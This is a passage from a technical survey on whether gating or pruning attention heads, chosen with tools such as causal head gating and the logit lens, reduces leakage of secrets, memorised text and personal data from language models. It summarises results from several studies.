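where z̄ is the head's average output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that mean ablation reduces the risk of producing internal states that never occur in normal use, but only partly solves the problem. One reason is that an average over thousands of texts may be a state that no single text would produce. It is also the same at every position, so the head stops responding to anything in the current text, including grammar.

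In mean ablation, the texts used to compute the average determine what information about a secret remains. If every prompt in the sample contains a secrecy instruction with a different word, the average still carries the information that there is a secret, but not which word it is. An average over ordinary text carries neither. If all the prompts use the secret word itself, such as "violin", mean ablation puts the secret back.

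A key gate avoids some of this because the attention weights still add up to one and the head's output is still a mixture of values from the actual text, though it may be a mixture the model would never otherwise produce. Any of these operations can change a story just by disturbing the computation, so a fall in leakage needs a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks attention between parts of a prompt that lists several options, and compares each block with blocks on other connections in the same layers. The equivalent here would be to gate a harmless word near "violin" with the same strength and see whether the story loses its instruments anyway.

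### Causal head gating

Ablating heads one at a time requires a separate test for each head and can miss heads that do the same job. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fits gates for all heads at once, so it can account for this overlap.

They freeze the model and give each head a gate G between 0 and 1. A dataset of prompts x and target texts y defines the task. Gradient descent then adjusts the gates to minimise:

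loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ log [G ÷ (1 − G)]

The first term falls when the gated model assigns higher probability to the target texts. The second term pushes every gate up when λ is positive and down when λ is negative. The method clips the second term so that it stops pushing gates that are already close to 0 or 1. Ren and colleagues, who use the same procedure, clip at ±4, which corresponds to gates of about 0.02 and 0.98.

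The fitting has three stages. The first sets λ to zero and finds gates that suit the task. These gates aren't enough to classify heads, since a gate might end up near 1 because the head is useful or because nothing pushed it away. The method then trains two copies of these gates further, one with upward pressure, which gives G⁺, and one with downward pressure, which gives G⁻. A head that is necessary for the task stays open in both copies, and one that harms the task stays closed in both. If a head makes no difference, the pressure alone determines its gate, which opens in G⁺ and closes in G⁻.

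| Class | Example G⁺ | Example G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.98 | 0.95 | G⁻ = 0.95 | Task gets worse |
| Interfering | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 − G⁺ = 0.95 | Task improves |
| Irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.04 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) = 0.91 | No change |

A head counts as "irrelevant" if its effect is too weak to keep its gate open under the pressure, so the label depends on how strong the pressure is. Suppose that opening a head from 0 to 1 lowers the first term linearly by c. Downward pressure then lowers the gate value G wherever c × G × (1 − G) is less than the size of λ. Since G × (1 − G) never exceeds 0.25, a pressure of 0.1 closes any head with a c below 0.4. A head with a c of 1 settles at about 0.89. Finding small leaks requires a weak pressure, because otherwise heads that each carry a little of the secret would all count as irrelevant.

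An investigator could apply the method to the violin story by using stories that hint at the secret as the target texts. The facilitating heads would then be the candidates for gating, because they contribute to the leak. Closing an interfering head would make the leak worse.

### How well the classes hold up

Nam and colleagues tested the classes on four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. They fitted the gates ten times for each model and task. They then ranked the heads by each score and, going down each ranking, compared the model's performance with each head fully on and fully off. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct answer less likely, and switching off irrelevant heads made almost no difference. Switching off interfering heads made the correct answer more likely, until no interfering heads remained.

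This confirms that the fitting worked, but the test conditions were favourable. Each head was tested with the other heads' G⁺ gates in place, as they were when its score was produced, and on the same measure the gates had been fitted to improve. A deployed gate would usually operate in a model whose other heads are all fully open. A comparison with activation patching on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct provides better evidence. Heads that patching had identified as important for simple word tasks and for abstract patterns had much higher facilitation scores than the rest.

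The classes are much less stable for individual heads than for the model as a whole. On average, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax and commonsense, and about half for mathematics, but the particular heads changed from one fit to the next. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten fits. For syntax, fewer than 2% were facilitating in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. A defender who suppresses the set found in one fit may therefore leave another set that can carry the same secret.

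In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test while studying why models answer when they should admit that they don't know. They added gates for feed-forward layers and fitted all the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in ten models. Across the models, a median of 5% of components mattered, and about a quarter of these were feed-forward layers, which attention gates can't control. The researchers then removed the components that the method had labelled as promoting an answer. On questions not used in the fitting, the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart fell by 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.07 when they removed random sets of the same size.

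But removing those components also made the models answer more often. About 32% of decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3% went the other way. The components had been labelled by whether they pushed harder towards an answer on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, which doesn't show which way the model would lean without them. Labelling a head as promoting a leak by comparing stories with and without "violin" could mislead in the same way. The only safe check is to close the gate and measure the leak in the stories.

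The variant closest to a privacy defence is contrastive causal head gating. Nam and colleagues fit a single set of gates to two datasets, one to retain and one to forget:

contrastive loss = loss on retained data − loss on forgotten data

The researchers used six word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and presented each either as a list of examples or as a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks to suppress one format and retain the other, then tested them on the sixth. On plurals, gates fitted to suppress instructions cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates fitted to suppress examples did so completely, but also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Performance in the retained format held up on three or four of the six tasks, depending on which format was suppressed.

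For secrets, the retained data could be good stories with no trace of the secret, and the forgotten data could be stories that hint at it. The results on word tasks show that such a separation can extend beyond the fitting data, which matters because nobody can list every secret in advance. They also show how the separation can fail. This may be a greater risk for secrets, because writing a story that hints at a violin and writing one that doesn't surely share more heads than reading examples and following instructions do.

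### Indirect paths

Even a perfect gate on "violin" may block only one of the routes from the secret to the story, because later positions, such as the full stop, may already contain information from that word. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect routes between two tokens the "runway". A later position can change how much it attends to the full stop, but it can't separate what came from "violin" from everything else stored there.

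The earlier example shows how a key gate can strengthen this route. Suppose that in a lower layer the full stop attended to "violin" with weight 0.4. The current position then receives the secret directly with weight 0.5 and through the full stop with weight 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total of 0.62. A key gate with u = −2 at the current position lowers the direct weight to 0.12, but it also raises attention to the full stop to 0.53, which increases the indirect weight to 0.21. The total falls to 0.33, about half the original and much more than the 0.12 that the gated head's attention pattern would suggest. With u = −∞, the direct weight is zero and the indirect weight is 0.24.

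These products measure influence only roughly, because the value and output matrices determine what each step copies. But Lee and Clark give them a theoretical basis by proving an upper limit on how strongly one position can depend on another. The limit sums such products over all the routes between the two positions.

Experiments on factual questions suggest that real models use indirect routes. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia 2.8B. Some heads favoured the right answer partly through what they read at "is in the country of", which alone gives no hint of Italy. The researchers attribute this to information already moved there from "Colosseum", though they didn't study the movement rigorously. They also warn that crediting a head's output to the tokens it attends to may mislead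 in longer texts, where models can store information on tokens in between.

Geva and colleagues measured the direct route in GPT-2 and GPT-J by setting u to −∞ in every head for a window of neighbouring layers. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject of a factual sentence, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The at least 40% that remained could be due to indirect routes or to direct attention in layers outside the window, which was nine layers wide in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

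They also found that these routes may no longer carry the word itself. Early feed-forward layers add related ideas to the subject's position. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the logit lens on GPT-J showed "music", "piano" and "violin" among the top tokens at that position. If the same happens to the secret "violin", its position would hold something like "strings" and "bow" by the middle layers, and the full stop could copy those. Searching the full stop for "violin" with the lens might then find nothing.

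The gate's timing therefore matters as much as its strength. To save work, a model stores the keys and values of every position it has processed and reuses them for each new token. If a service switches on a key gate only when the story begins, the full stop's stored keys and values still contain what they absorbed from the prompt. Changing them requires processing the prompt again with the gate on. In the example, a gate of u = −2 that also applies to the full stop lowers the full stop's attention to "violin" from 0.4 to 0.08 and the total that reaches the current position from 0.33 to 0.16.

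Setting u to −∞ for every later position, in every head and layer, from the start of the prompt, would block all the routes. But this is almost the same as deleting the word from the prompt, as Zhang's role-play filter did. Gating has an advantage over deletion only when the model still needs the secret for its task. Some heads must then still attend to the secret, and any of them can pass it on.

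## How does the logit lens help choose what to gate?

An engineer who can't delete the secret has to decide which attention heads can keep attending to it and which to suppress. Attention weights are a poor guide because they show where a head reads but not what it writes. Direct logit attribution shows what a head writes by applying the unembedding to that head's output instead of to the whole residual stream.

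### Crediting a word to a head

The final residual vector is a sum, so each head has its own share of a token's logit:

contribution of a head to token t = u_t · o

Here u_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, and o is what the head adds to the stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. In practice, one first rescales o by the factor that the final normalisation applied to the whole vector. The head promotes the token if the result is positive and suppresses it if the result is negative.

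A head's output is also a sum, over the positions it attends to, so the contribution splits by source:

contribution from position j = a_j (u_t · W_O v_j)

This split helps in choosing where to put a gate. A key gate on the word "violin" can stop a head that gets "violin" from the word itself, but if the head gets it from the full stop, the gate has to go somewhere else.

Suppose that three heads in the last layer of the toy model write the following:

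| Head | Attention to "violin" | Output | Effect on "violin" | Effect on "table" | Effect on "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (1, 0.2) | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| B | 0.7 | (−0.6, 0.1) | −1.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.5) | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

Heads A and B, together with the rest of the model, produce the final state (0.2, 1.4), which gives "violin" a probability of 7%. Someone who chose heads by their attention would close head B, which would raise the probability of "violin" to 19%. Closing head A instead would lower it to 2%.

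Real models contain much of this opposition. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) attributed predictions to components in 18 models, counting each feed-forward unit and each channel of an attention head separately. The contributions against the predicted token typically added up to seven times the net contribution in its favour. Ranking components by absolute size therefore mixes those that produce a word with those that oppose it, and makes a single prediction seem to depend on thousands of them. When Oskin measured against the net instead, 53 components accounted for 90% of a prediction in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Keeping just eight components at that position and setting the others there to zero still produced the same token, while eight random components never did so in 115 attempts. Such small sets are encouraging for gating, although some of the components are feed-forward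 units.

### A head that holds a word back

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a real counterpart of head B. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words in a text tend to recur. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

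The weights imply that when this head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most, for 85% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, using the logit lens to identify the words the model was about to repeat. The reduced head kept 77% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

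If a story is about to mention an instrument and "violin" is in the prompt, a head like this would attend strongly to the secret and lower its score. Gating the head could turn a thematic leak into a literal one. The Llama head that attended more to a concept when the prompt banned it could be either a suppressor or an amplifier, since its attention pattern fits both. The sign of its contribution to the concept's score would help show which it is.

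Heads like these also appear outside copy suppression. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model that fills in Sudoku-style grids. Some of its heads lower the logit of a digit already in the same row, column or box. Mean-ablating two of these heads raised the logits of the digits they suppress by 1.4 and 1.7, while the control logits fell by about 0.2.

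Suppressing heads also make ablations harder to interpret. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and then has Mary give a bottle of milk to someone, GPT-2 small completes it with "John", mainly through three heads that copy the name. When McDougall and colleagues ablated those three heads, later heads partly compensated. Two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less of a prediction to suppress. Other heads started copying the name. Closing the heads that copy a secret may therefore lower the secret's logit by less than attribution predicts.

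### Heads that write without copying

Searching for heads that copy "violin" would miss a head that reads "violin" and writes "bow". In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) introduced Logit-Contribution Scoring to find heads like this. They used NoLiMa, a test in which the model must use a sentence hidden in a long text to answer a question that it can't answer by matching words. The answer might be "Yuki" when the useful clue is "Eiffel Tower". In their illustration, one head gives the clue 30% of its attention but contributes almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while another gives a clue 8% and adds 1.3 to the logit.

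The method attributes the answer's logit to each head, position by position, and then computes:

score = contribution from the hidden sentence − average contribution from an equally long stretch elsewhere

In an example with invented numbers, a 12-token sentence contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction removes heads that promote the answer whichever tokens they attend to. The final score is an average over many answers.

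To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average query, so that its attention no longer responded to the current text. This is milder than closing a head gate, because the head still produces output. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, doing this to the top 50 reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. With 50 heads chosen by an older method that looks for literal copying, the overlap fell only to 0.292. Replacing the queries of random heads made little difference.

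Accuracy also fell on tests that were not used in the selection. It dropped from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following an object through a story. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts stored in the weights stayed near their original levels.

Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that contributed strongly to the answer, but mostly from other parts of the text, to check that the drop in score was not simply due to removing heads that write towards the answer. Performance on NoLiMa hardly changed, so the source of a contribution matters as well as its size.

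The advantage over attention is less consistent. When the researchers kept the subtraction but scored heads by attention alone, the heads they found were less important in three of six models and about equally important in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention reduced the overlap to 0.118, while ablating 20 chosen by what they write reduced it only to 0.369. On MuSiQue and BABILong, ablating the heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring caused the largest drop in only six of twelve comparisons.

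For the violin story, the secret could replace the hidden sentence, and "bow" and "strings" could replace the answer. Someone would have to list the giveaway words in advance, which is difficult because a story can hint at a violin in so many ways. The drop on MuSiQue suggests that removing these heads would also make the model less useful, because it needs them to use anything in its prompt. A key gate on "violin" alone would let the heads keep attending to everything else. They seem to be the wrong target for memorised facts, since the model could still recall facts from its weights without them.

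### Choosing heads by topic

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use a list of words about a topic to choose heads. They collect each head's outputs over many prompts and measure how much of the variation in those outputs they can reconstruct from the unembedding rows of the listed words. They treat the heads with the best reconstruction as specialised in the topic. For comparison, they rank heads with the plain logit lens, by the average logit that each head gives to the listed words.

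In Mistral-7B, inverting eight heads that specialised in country names, by multiplying their outputs by −1, noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer is a country, and reduced it less on other questions. Inverting heads chosen by the plain lens reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of question. Selecting heads by high average logit therefore found useful ones but did not reveal what they were specifically useful for.

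The gap was smaller for toxic language. Inverting 32 specialised heads cut the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another, compared with 29% and 32% for heads chosen by the plain logit lens. Inverting random heads raised the number by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second.

In LLaVA, a model that describes images, inverting 16 attention heads almost eliminated colour words from captions, which kept more than 80% of their original quality score. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". This is the closest result to removing a theme. However, inverting a head pushes the text away from the topic, while closing it only removes its contribution. If the topic is a secret, inversion might make the model avoid it conspicuously. That kind of avoidance revealed words in stories when the prompt told the model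 to hide them.

Neither a word list nor the logit lens can represent whether the model may reveal something. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead uses probes to rank heads by how well their outputs distinguish cases where disclosure is allowed from cases where it isn't, and selects the top 30. Probing can find heads that respond to the disclosure rule and not just to the protected word.

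### Choosing a depth

The lens can also suggest which layer to gate. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) try to reduce what they call "input–output leakage", which is a prediction problem and has nothing to do with privacy. At each position, a model starts from the current token and has to predict the next one. The residual stream keeps carrying the current token into later layers, where it can interfere with the prediction.

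The logit lens was applied to Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences to check at each layer whether the top five tokens included the current token or the next one. The shift from the current token to the next came late, at around layer 17 of 26. At the position of the word "musical" in one article, the lens returned "musical" up to layer 20 and "instrument", a plausible next word, from layer 21. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at other depths.

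To weaken the influence of the current token, Lys and colleagues multiplied the residual vector by a number α before adding a layer's output:

new vector = α × old vector + layer output

They trained small models of 150 million parameters with this change. Some had α fixed below 1 at a single layer, while others used a learned gate to control where the stream was weakened. Models with the learned gate scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the unmodified model on all four text benchmarks. Models with a fixed α improved less, and their results depended heavily on which layer was weakened.

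The lens reading did not predict the best layer, however. The best fixed choice was the first layer and the learned gate ended up at the last, while the lens showed the change about two-thirds of the way up Gemma. The models differ in size and design, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they offer little support for placing a gate where the lens shows a transition. This gate would also be poorly suited to protecting secrets, because it scales down everything in the stream at once, including the request for a story, and leaves the attention paths from "violin" open.

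### When later heads erase earlier ones

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception in GELU-4L, a four-layer research model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that is still fully present after the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then write roughly its opposite, leaving only 12% of it after that layer. When the researchers hid the early head's output from the values that the third-layer heads read, 91% remained. The six heads were therefore reacting to the early head's output, not cancelling it by coincidence.

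Attribution can give too much credit to an early head whose output later heads partly cancel. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution suggests that the early head helped the model choose "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text, so the head can't have been responding to the cupboard. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect on the choice between the top two tokens.

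Closing the early head might achieve little, because the later heads would then have less to erase. Closing the later heads could make the leak worse if the early head's output carried "violin", because that output would stay in the stream.

The GELU-4L result concerns one head in one small model. Oskin's measurements suggest the danger is greatest in the early layers. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third kept up to eight-tenths.

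Attribution can also miss heads that matter. A head that copies "violin" to the full stop adds nothing at the position where the model is writing the story, so its direct contribution there is zero even if the leak depends on it. Gema and colleagues point out that attribution also misses a head whose output favours the answer only after a feed-forward layer has transformed it. Replacing the plain unembedding with a tuned lens didn't solve this, but it did reveal two candidate heads in layer 11 of Gemma-3-27B that the plain unembedding had ranked too low.

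Researchers usually use attribution to shortlist heads, then confirm the choice with ablation or activation patching, which measure a head's total effect on the output, including its effect through later layers. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding patching and also testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant bias towards one word averages out. Patching can change the shortlist a great deal. When researchers patched heads one at a time, the ten with the largest effects included only two of the ten that Logit-Contribution Scoring ranked highest in Qwen3-8B, and three of the ten in Gemma-3-12B.

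The attribution may still be right despite this small overlap. Patching a single head can understate its importance when other heads do the same job, and ablating the top 50 together did destroy retrieval. An engineer should therefore test the heads as the group that the gates will close. Patching every head takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as scoring them all by attribution, so the shortlist is useful in a large model. Causal head gating, which fits all the gates together, could then refine it.

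### Locate, gate and re-read

For the violin story, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. Run the same request with "violin" and with several other secrets. Wherever the story uses a giveaway word such as "bow", attribute that word's logit to heads and source positions. Subtract what the same heads contribute to "bow" under the other secrets, and keep the signs.
2. Take the heads with the largest positive differences and replace their outputs with those from a run with another secret, first one at a time and then together. Do the same with random heads from the same layers.
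3. Gate the heads that pass this test. Use a key gate if the contribution comes from "violin" itself. If it comes from the full stop, look in lower layers for the heads that brought it there. Leave suppressing heads open.
4. Read the model again with the gates on, at every layer and at several positions. If "violin" or "bow" reappears further up, a backup head or an indirect route is probably carrying it.
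5. Generate new stories with secrets that played no part in the selection, and measure both the leak and the quality of the writing.

The second reading matters because a gated model, like the one in the guessing-game experiment from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), might still represent a secret that it doesn't write. A differently worded request could then reveal it. A low lens reading is ambiguous, so it would be useful to also train a linear probe on the gated model.

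No published study appears to have used the logit lens on a leak of private or secret information to choose attention gates, then measured that leak in the same model before and after closing them. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) comes close, because it applies both the lens and head ablation to memorised text, but in separate analyses. It uses the lens to follow the model's predictions through the layers and ablation to rank heads by importance. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removes heads to reduce memorised output and explains the effect by what those heads add to the residual stream, but it selects them because they aren't needed for a benchmark.

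Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, use the lens and direct logit attribution to study leaks of personal data. They add or remove a direction in the residual stream and don't gate any heads. Adding the direction in early layers increased leakage most, but the higher probabilities for personal data appeared only in later layers. The best place to gate may therefore be several layers before the one where the lens first shows a secret.

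## Does gating reduce leakage of memorised text and personal data?

Suppressing attention can sharply reduce how often a model reproduces its training data, at least in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three studies have measured this effect, all for information stored in the weights rather than personal data that a user supplies in the prompt.

### Counting verbatim recall

The standard test gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and counts the passage as memorised only if the model continues it exactly, token for token. A typical version uses 32 tokens as the opening and the next 32 as the target. The model decodes greedily, always taking the most probable token.

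Short targets make this test unreliable, because a good model can guess them without having memorised them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles that appeared after training ended. With 10-token targets, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, which it can't have memorised. So the model may have simply guessed about a quarter of the training passages it completed. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

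Greedy decoding can also miss text that a model has memorised. Suppose a gate leaves 31 of a passage's 32 tokens certain but lowers the probability of the remaining one to 40%, just behind another token at 45%. Greedy decoding then never reproduces the passage, but sampling ten continuations produces it in full at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%.

Some memorised text is too improbable to extract by sampling. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book lay in passages to which the model assigned a higher probability than to any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author, a sign that it had memorised them. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A gate could make a passage too improbable to extract in that many attempts, yet leave it probable enough to indicate memorisation.

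### Why removing attention can stop a recitation

Feed-forward layers seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, but attention carries the cue that retrieves it, and reciting a memorised passage requires the right cue at every step. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right reproduces a 32-token passage 72% of the time, but at 90% per token this falls to 3%. Modest damage to retrieval can therefore prevent exact recitation while doing little harm to ordinary writing, where many continuations are acceptable.

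In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) identified a set of 141 connections in GPT-Neo-125M, 0.43% of the total, that start a recitation. When they replaced the signals on these connections with signals from matched prompts, the rate at which the model continued a recitation it had already begun fell from 97% to about 13%. They suggest that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is stored more widely through the model. If so, disrupting the trigger would stop the recitation without erasing the memorised text.

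The circuit performed poorly with zeros or averages in place of signals from matched prompts. A head gate also uses zeros or averages, so it may not target the trigger as precisely.

### Removing heads that a benchmark doesn't need

The researchers behind *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* trained a gate for every attention head, with each gate either fully open or fully closed. They left the rest of the model unchanged and minimised:

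loss = max(0, gated model's loss − original model's loss) + λ × sum of gate values

The first term applies only when the gated model predicts text worse than the original. The second term pushes gates to close. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers kept the set of gates with which the model had predicted text best relative to the original, and set the output of every closed head to zero. They chose the gates using one of two benchmarks, WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) or LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), and did not use memorised text for this choice.

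The next test used passages that the original models recited in full. The table gives results for 32-token openings. The benchmark scores are perplexity for WikiText (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) and accuracy for LAMBADA. The control removed the same number of heads at random, and its results are averaged over five runs.

| Model and benchmark | Heads removed | Passages recited | Recited after random removal | Benchmark score | Score after random removal |
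|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 330 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 |
| GPT-2-XL, LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 1,133 | 330 | 61.3% → 61.5% | 20.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 6,995 | 7,326 | 74.9% → 75.4% | 36.2% |
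| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 7,222 | 7,503 | 78.1% → 77.6% | 41.0% |

Removing random heads reduced recitation nearly as much as removing the chosen ones, and in the LAMBADA runs on Pythia the difference was tiny. So the careful selection mainly protected the benchmark score. The fall in recitation seems to come from removing a large number of heads, whichever they are. (The control for GPT-2-XL is less trustworthy, because its recitation counts are identical on both benchmarks even though the number of removed heads differs.)

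The test also favours any change to the model because it uses only passages that the original recites. The count can fall but not rise, even if the pruned model recites passages that the original doesn't.

The proposed mechanism is that many heads normally promote the same memorised continuation. On memorised text, heads more often gave over 95% of their attention to a single token, and more of them attended to the same token. The models also made predictions with unusually high confidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the logit of the top token exceeded that of the runner-up by 8.79 on average, compared with 2.01 on other text. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up. After pruning, the gap on memorised text was 3.60, which makes the top token about 37 times as probable, while the gap on other text barely changed, at 1.86.

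These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't show that the concentrated attention causes the confidence. The remaining gap is almost twice the gap on other text. Some of this difference may arise because the text is easy to predict anyway, but the difference could also mean that the pruned model still favours the memorised wording and would produce it under sampling.

### Bypassing attention in the late layers

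Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off attention between tokens one layer at a time. Setting a layer's attention output to zero tends to make a model produce gibberish, so they made each token attend only to itself. This is the same as applying a key gate of −∞ to every earlier token in every head of the layer. The feed-forward layer still runs.

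The experiments covered two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models with between 1.3 and 12 billion parameters. They used 15,000 passages for each family, over 90% of which all the family's models could recite. They measured utility on five benchmarks, including LAMBADA, WikiText and multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physical tasks.

Bypassing most early layers stopped the recitation but left the model's accuracy no better than chance. In the last quarter of the layers, bypassing a single layer often reduced recitation substantially with little loss on the benchmarks. Bypassing that whole quarter brought exact recitation close to zero and harmed performance less than bypassing any other quarter. The results appear only as graphs, without exact percentages. Bypassing a single layer had less effect in larger models, so it is risky to assume the result holds for today's much larger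 ones.

Bypassing the first layer sometimes left benchmark scores high even though the model could no longer write coherent text, which casts doubt on the benchmarks as a measure of writing ability.

Menta and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a bypass can change a layer's output. Ordinary attention gives the last position a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and the bypass gives it only its own vector. The difference between the two is at most M(1 − α), where α is the weight that the position already gave itself and M is the largest distance between its vector and any other. Adding the feed-forward layer, which they approximate with a matrix W, gives:

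size of change ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + approximation error

‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. If M is 2, ‖W‖ is 0.5 and α is 0.7, the limit is 0.9 plus the error. If α is 0.2 instead, the limit rises to 2.4 plus the error, because the position relies more on other tokens.

A second theorem gives (1 + ‖W‖)(1 + α) as the upper limit on how much the next layer can multiply the change. With the same numbers, this is 2.55 per layer, or about 42 over four layers. The limit is therefore higher for a change in an early layer than for one near the output, but the real change may be much smaller. The proof also leaves out normalisation and considers only the last position, while the experiment changed attention at every position. Most importantly, the limits are the same for memorised and ordinary text, so they can't explain why bypassing late layers would hurt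 recitation in particular.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) offer an explanation for that in *Guess or Recall?*. They trained image-recognition networks on Pythia's attention patterns to distinguish ordinary text from two kinds of memorised text. A model can mostly guess one kind from the opening, for example because the passage repeats itself, but has to recall the other. The patterns that identified recalled text were strongest in the last layers, where each position attended to the few tokens just before it, while those that identified ordinary text were strongest in the middle layers. If the last layers fill in the wording of a recalled passage but matter less for other text, bypassing them should have roughly the effect that Menta and colleagues found. Bypassing the last layers might leave guessed text intact, because it depended more on the lower layers, but a passage anyone could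 guess is less of a privacy problem.

Dentan and colleagues didn't ablate anything, and they studied the same family of models as Menta and colleagues. Their explanation is plausible but untested.

### Cutting the connections that carry personal data

*PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) cuts individual connections instead of closing whole heads. A connection carries one component's output to one later component, so cutting it can remove a head's influence on that component while keeping its influence on the others.

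The researchers fine-tuned six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-1.7B, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They aimed to suppress names, locations and what they call race, which includes nationality. For each type, they took 1,000 pieces of text and made altered copies, for example replacing "Berlin" with "New York". They then estimated how much each connection helped the model predict the original value, using gradients to approximate activation patching. They listed the top 5% or 1% of connections for each type and cut only those on all three lists, setting each one to zero or to its average value.

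For their attack, they generated 10,000 texts from an empty prompt rather than from training passages. They used software to find personal data in the texts and discarded any that the model had already produced before fine-tuning. Recall is the share of the personal data in the training set that appeared in these texts. Precision is the share of the personal data in the texts that came from the training set.

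For GPT-2 Large, cutting the connections reduced recall from about 11% to 1.8%, and perplexity rose from 9.1 by less than one point. For GPT-2 Medium, recall fell from 8.5% to 1.2% and perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. Hughes and colleagues report reductions in recall of 80 to 86% across the models, but write "up to 65%" in their abstract. They also give GPT-2 Medium's original recall as 7.0% in another table. The reduction in recall is probably large, but its exact size is uncertain.

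An earlier method that removes individual neurons lowered GPT-2 Large's recall only to 7.1%. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, lowered it to 5.4% in its mildest setting but raised perplexity to 12.0. Combining differential privacy with the cuts lowered recall to about 1% but raised precision to about 80%, so an attacker could be more confident that the items the model did leak were real.

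For any two of the three types of data, the models used many of the same components (54 to 96% overlap, depending on the model and the pair) but fewer of the same connections between them (23 to 50%). Hughes and colleagues think this explains why removing neurons to protect one type of data has sometimes increased leaks of another.

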